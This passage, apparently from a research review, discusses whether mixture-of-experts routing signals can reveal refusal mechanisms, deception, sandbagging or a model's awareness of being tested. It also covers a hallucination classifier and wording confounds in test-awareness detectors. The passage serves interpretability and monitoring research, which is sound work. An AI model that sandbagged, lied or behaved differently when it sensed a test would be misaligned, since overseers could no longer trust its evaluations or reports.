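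Refusals may depend partly on computation outside the experts, so even a complete list of the experts that contribute to them could leave out part of the mechanism. Marbut and colleagues found that the single-expert vectors had on average 54% of the whole-layer effect when restricted to the layer where whole-layer steering worked best. The whole-layer vector also includes what attention and earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The single-expert vectors were weaker still when the system prompt contained safety instructions, perhaps because those instructions affect the reply through attention.

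### Deception and awareness of being tested

There seems to be no published study of whether routing reveals deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or a model's awareness that it is being tested. The closest work, *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), describes a classifier that estimates whether each token a model writes is hallucinated, meaning invented or unsupported. The classifier combines measures of routing and of agreement between experts with information from attention and hidden states. But a model can hallucinate without any sign elsewhere in its computation that the statement is false, so detecting a hallucination doesn't show that the model is lying.

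Wording would be an even greater problem in detecting whether a model is aware of being tested than it is in detecting harmful requests. Test prompts often differ from ordinary ones in style, length and subject, so a classifier could tell them apart even if the model had not recognised the test.
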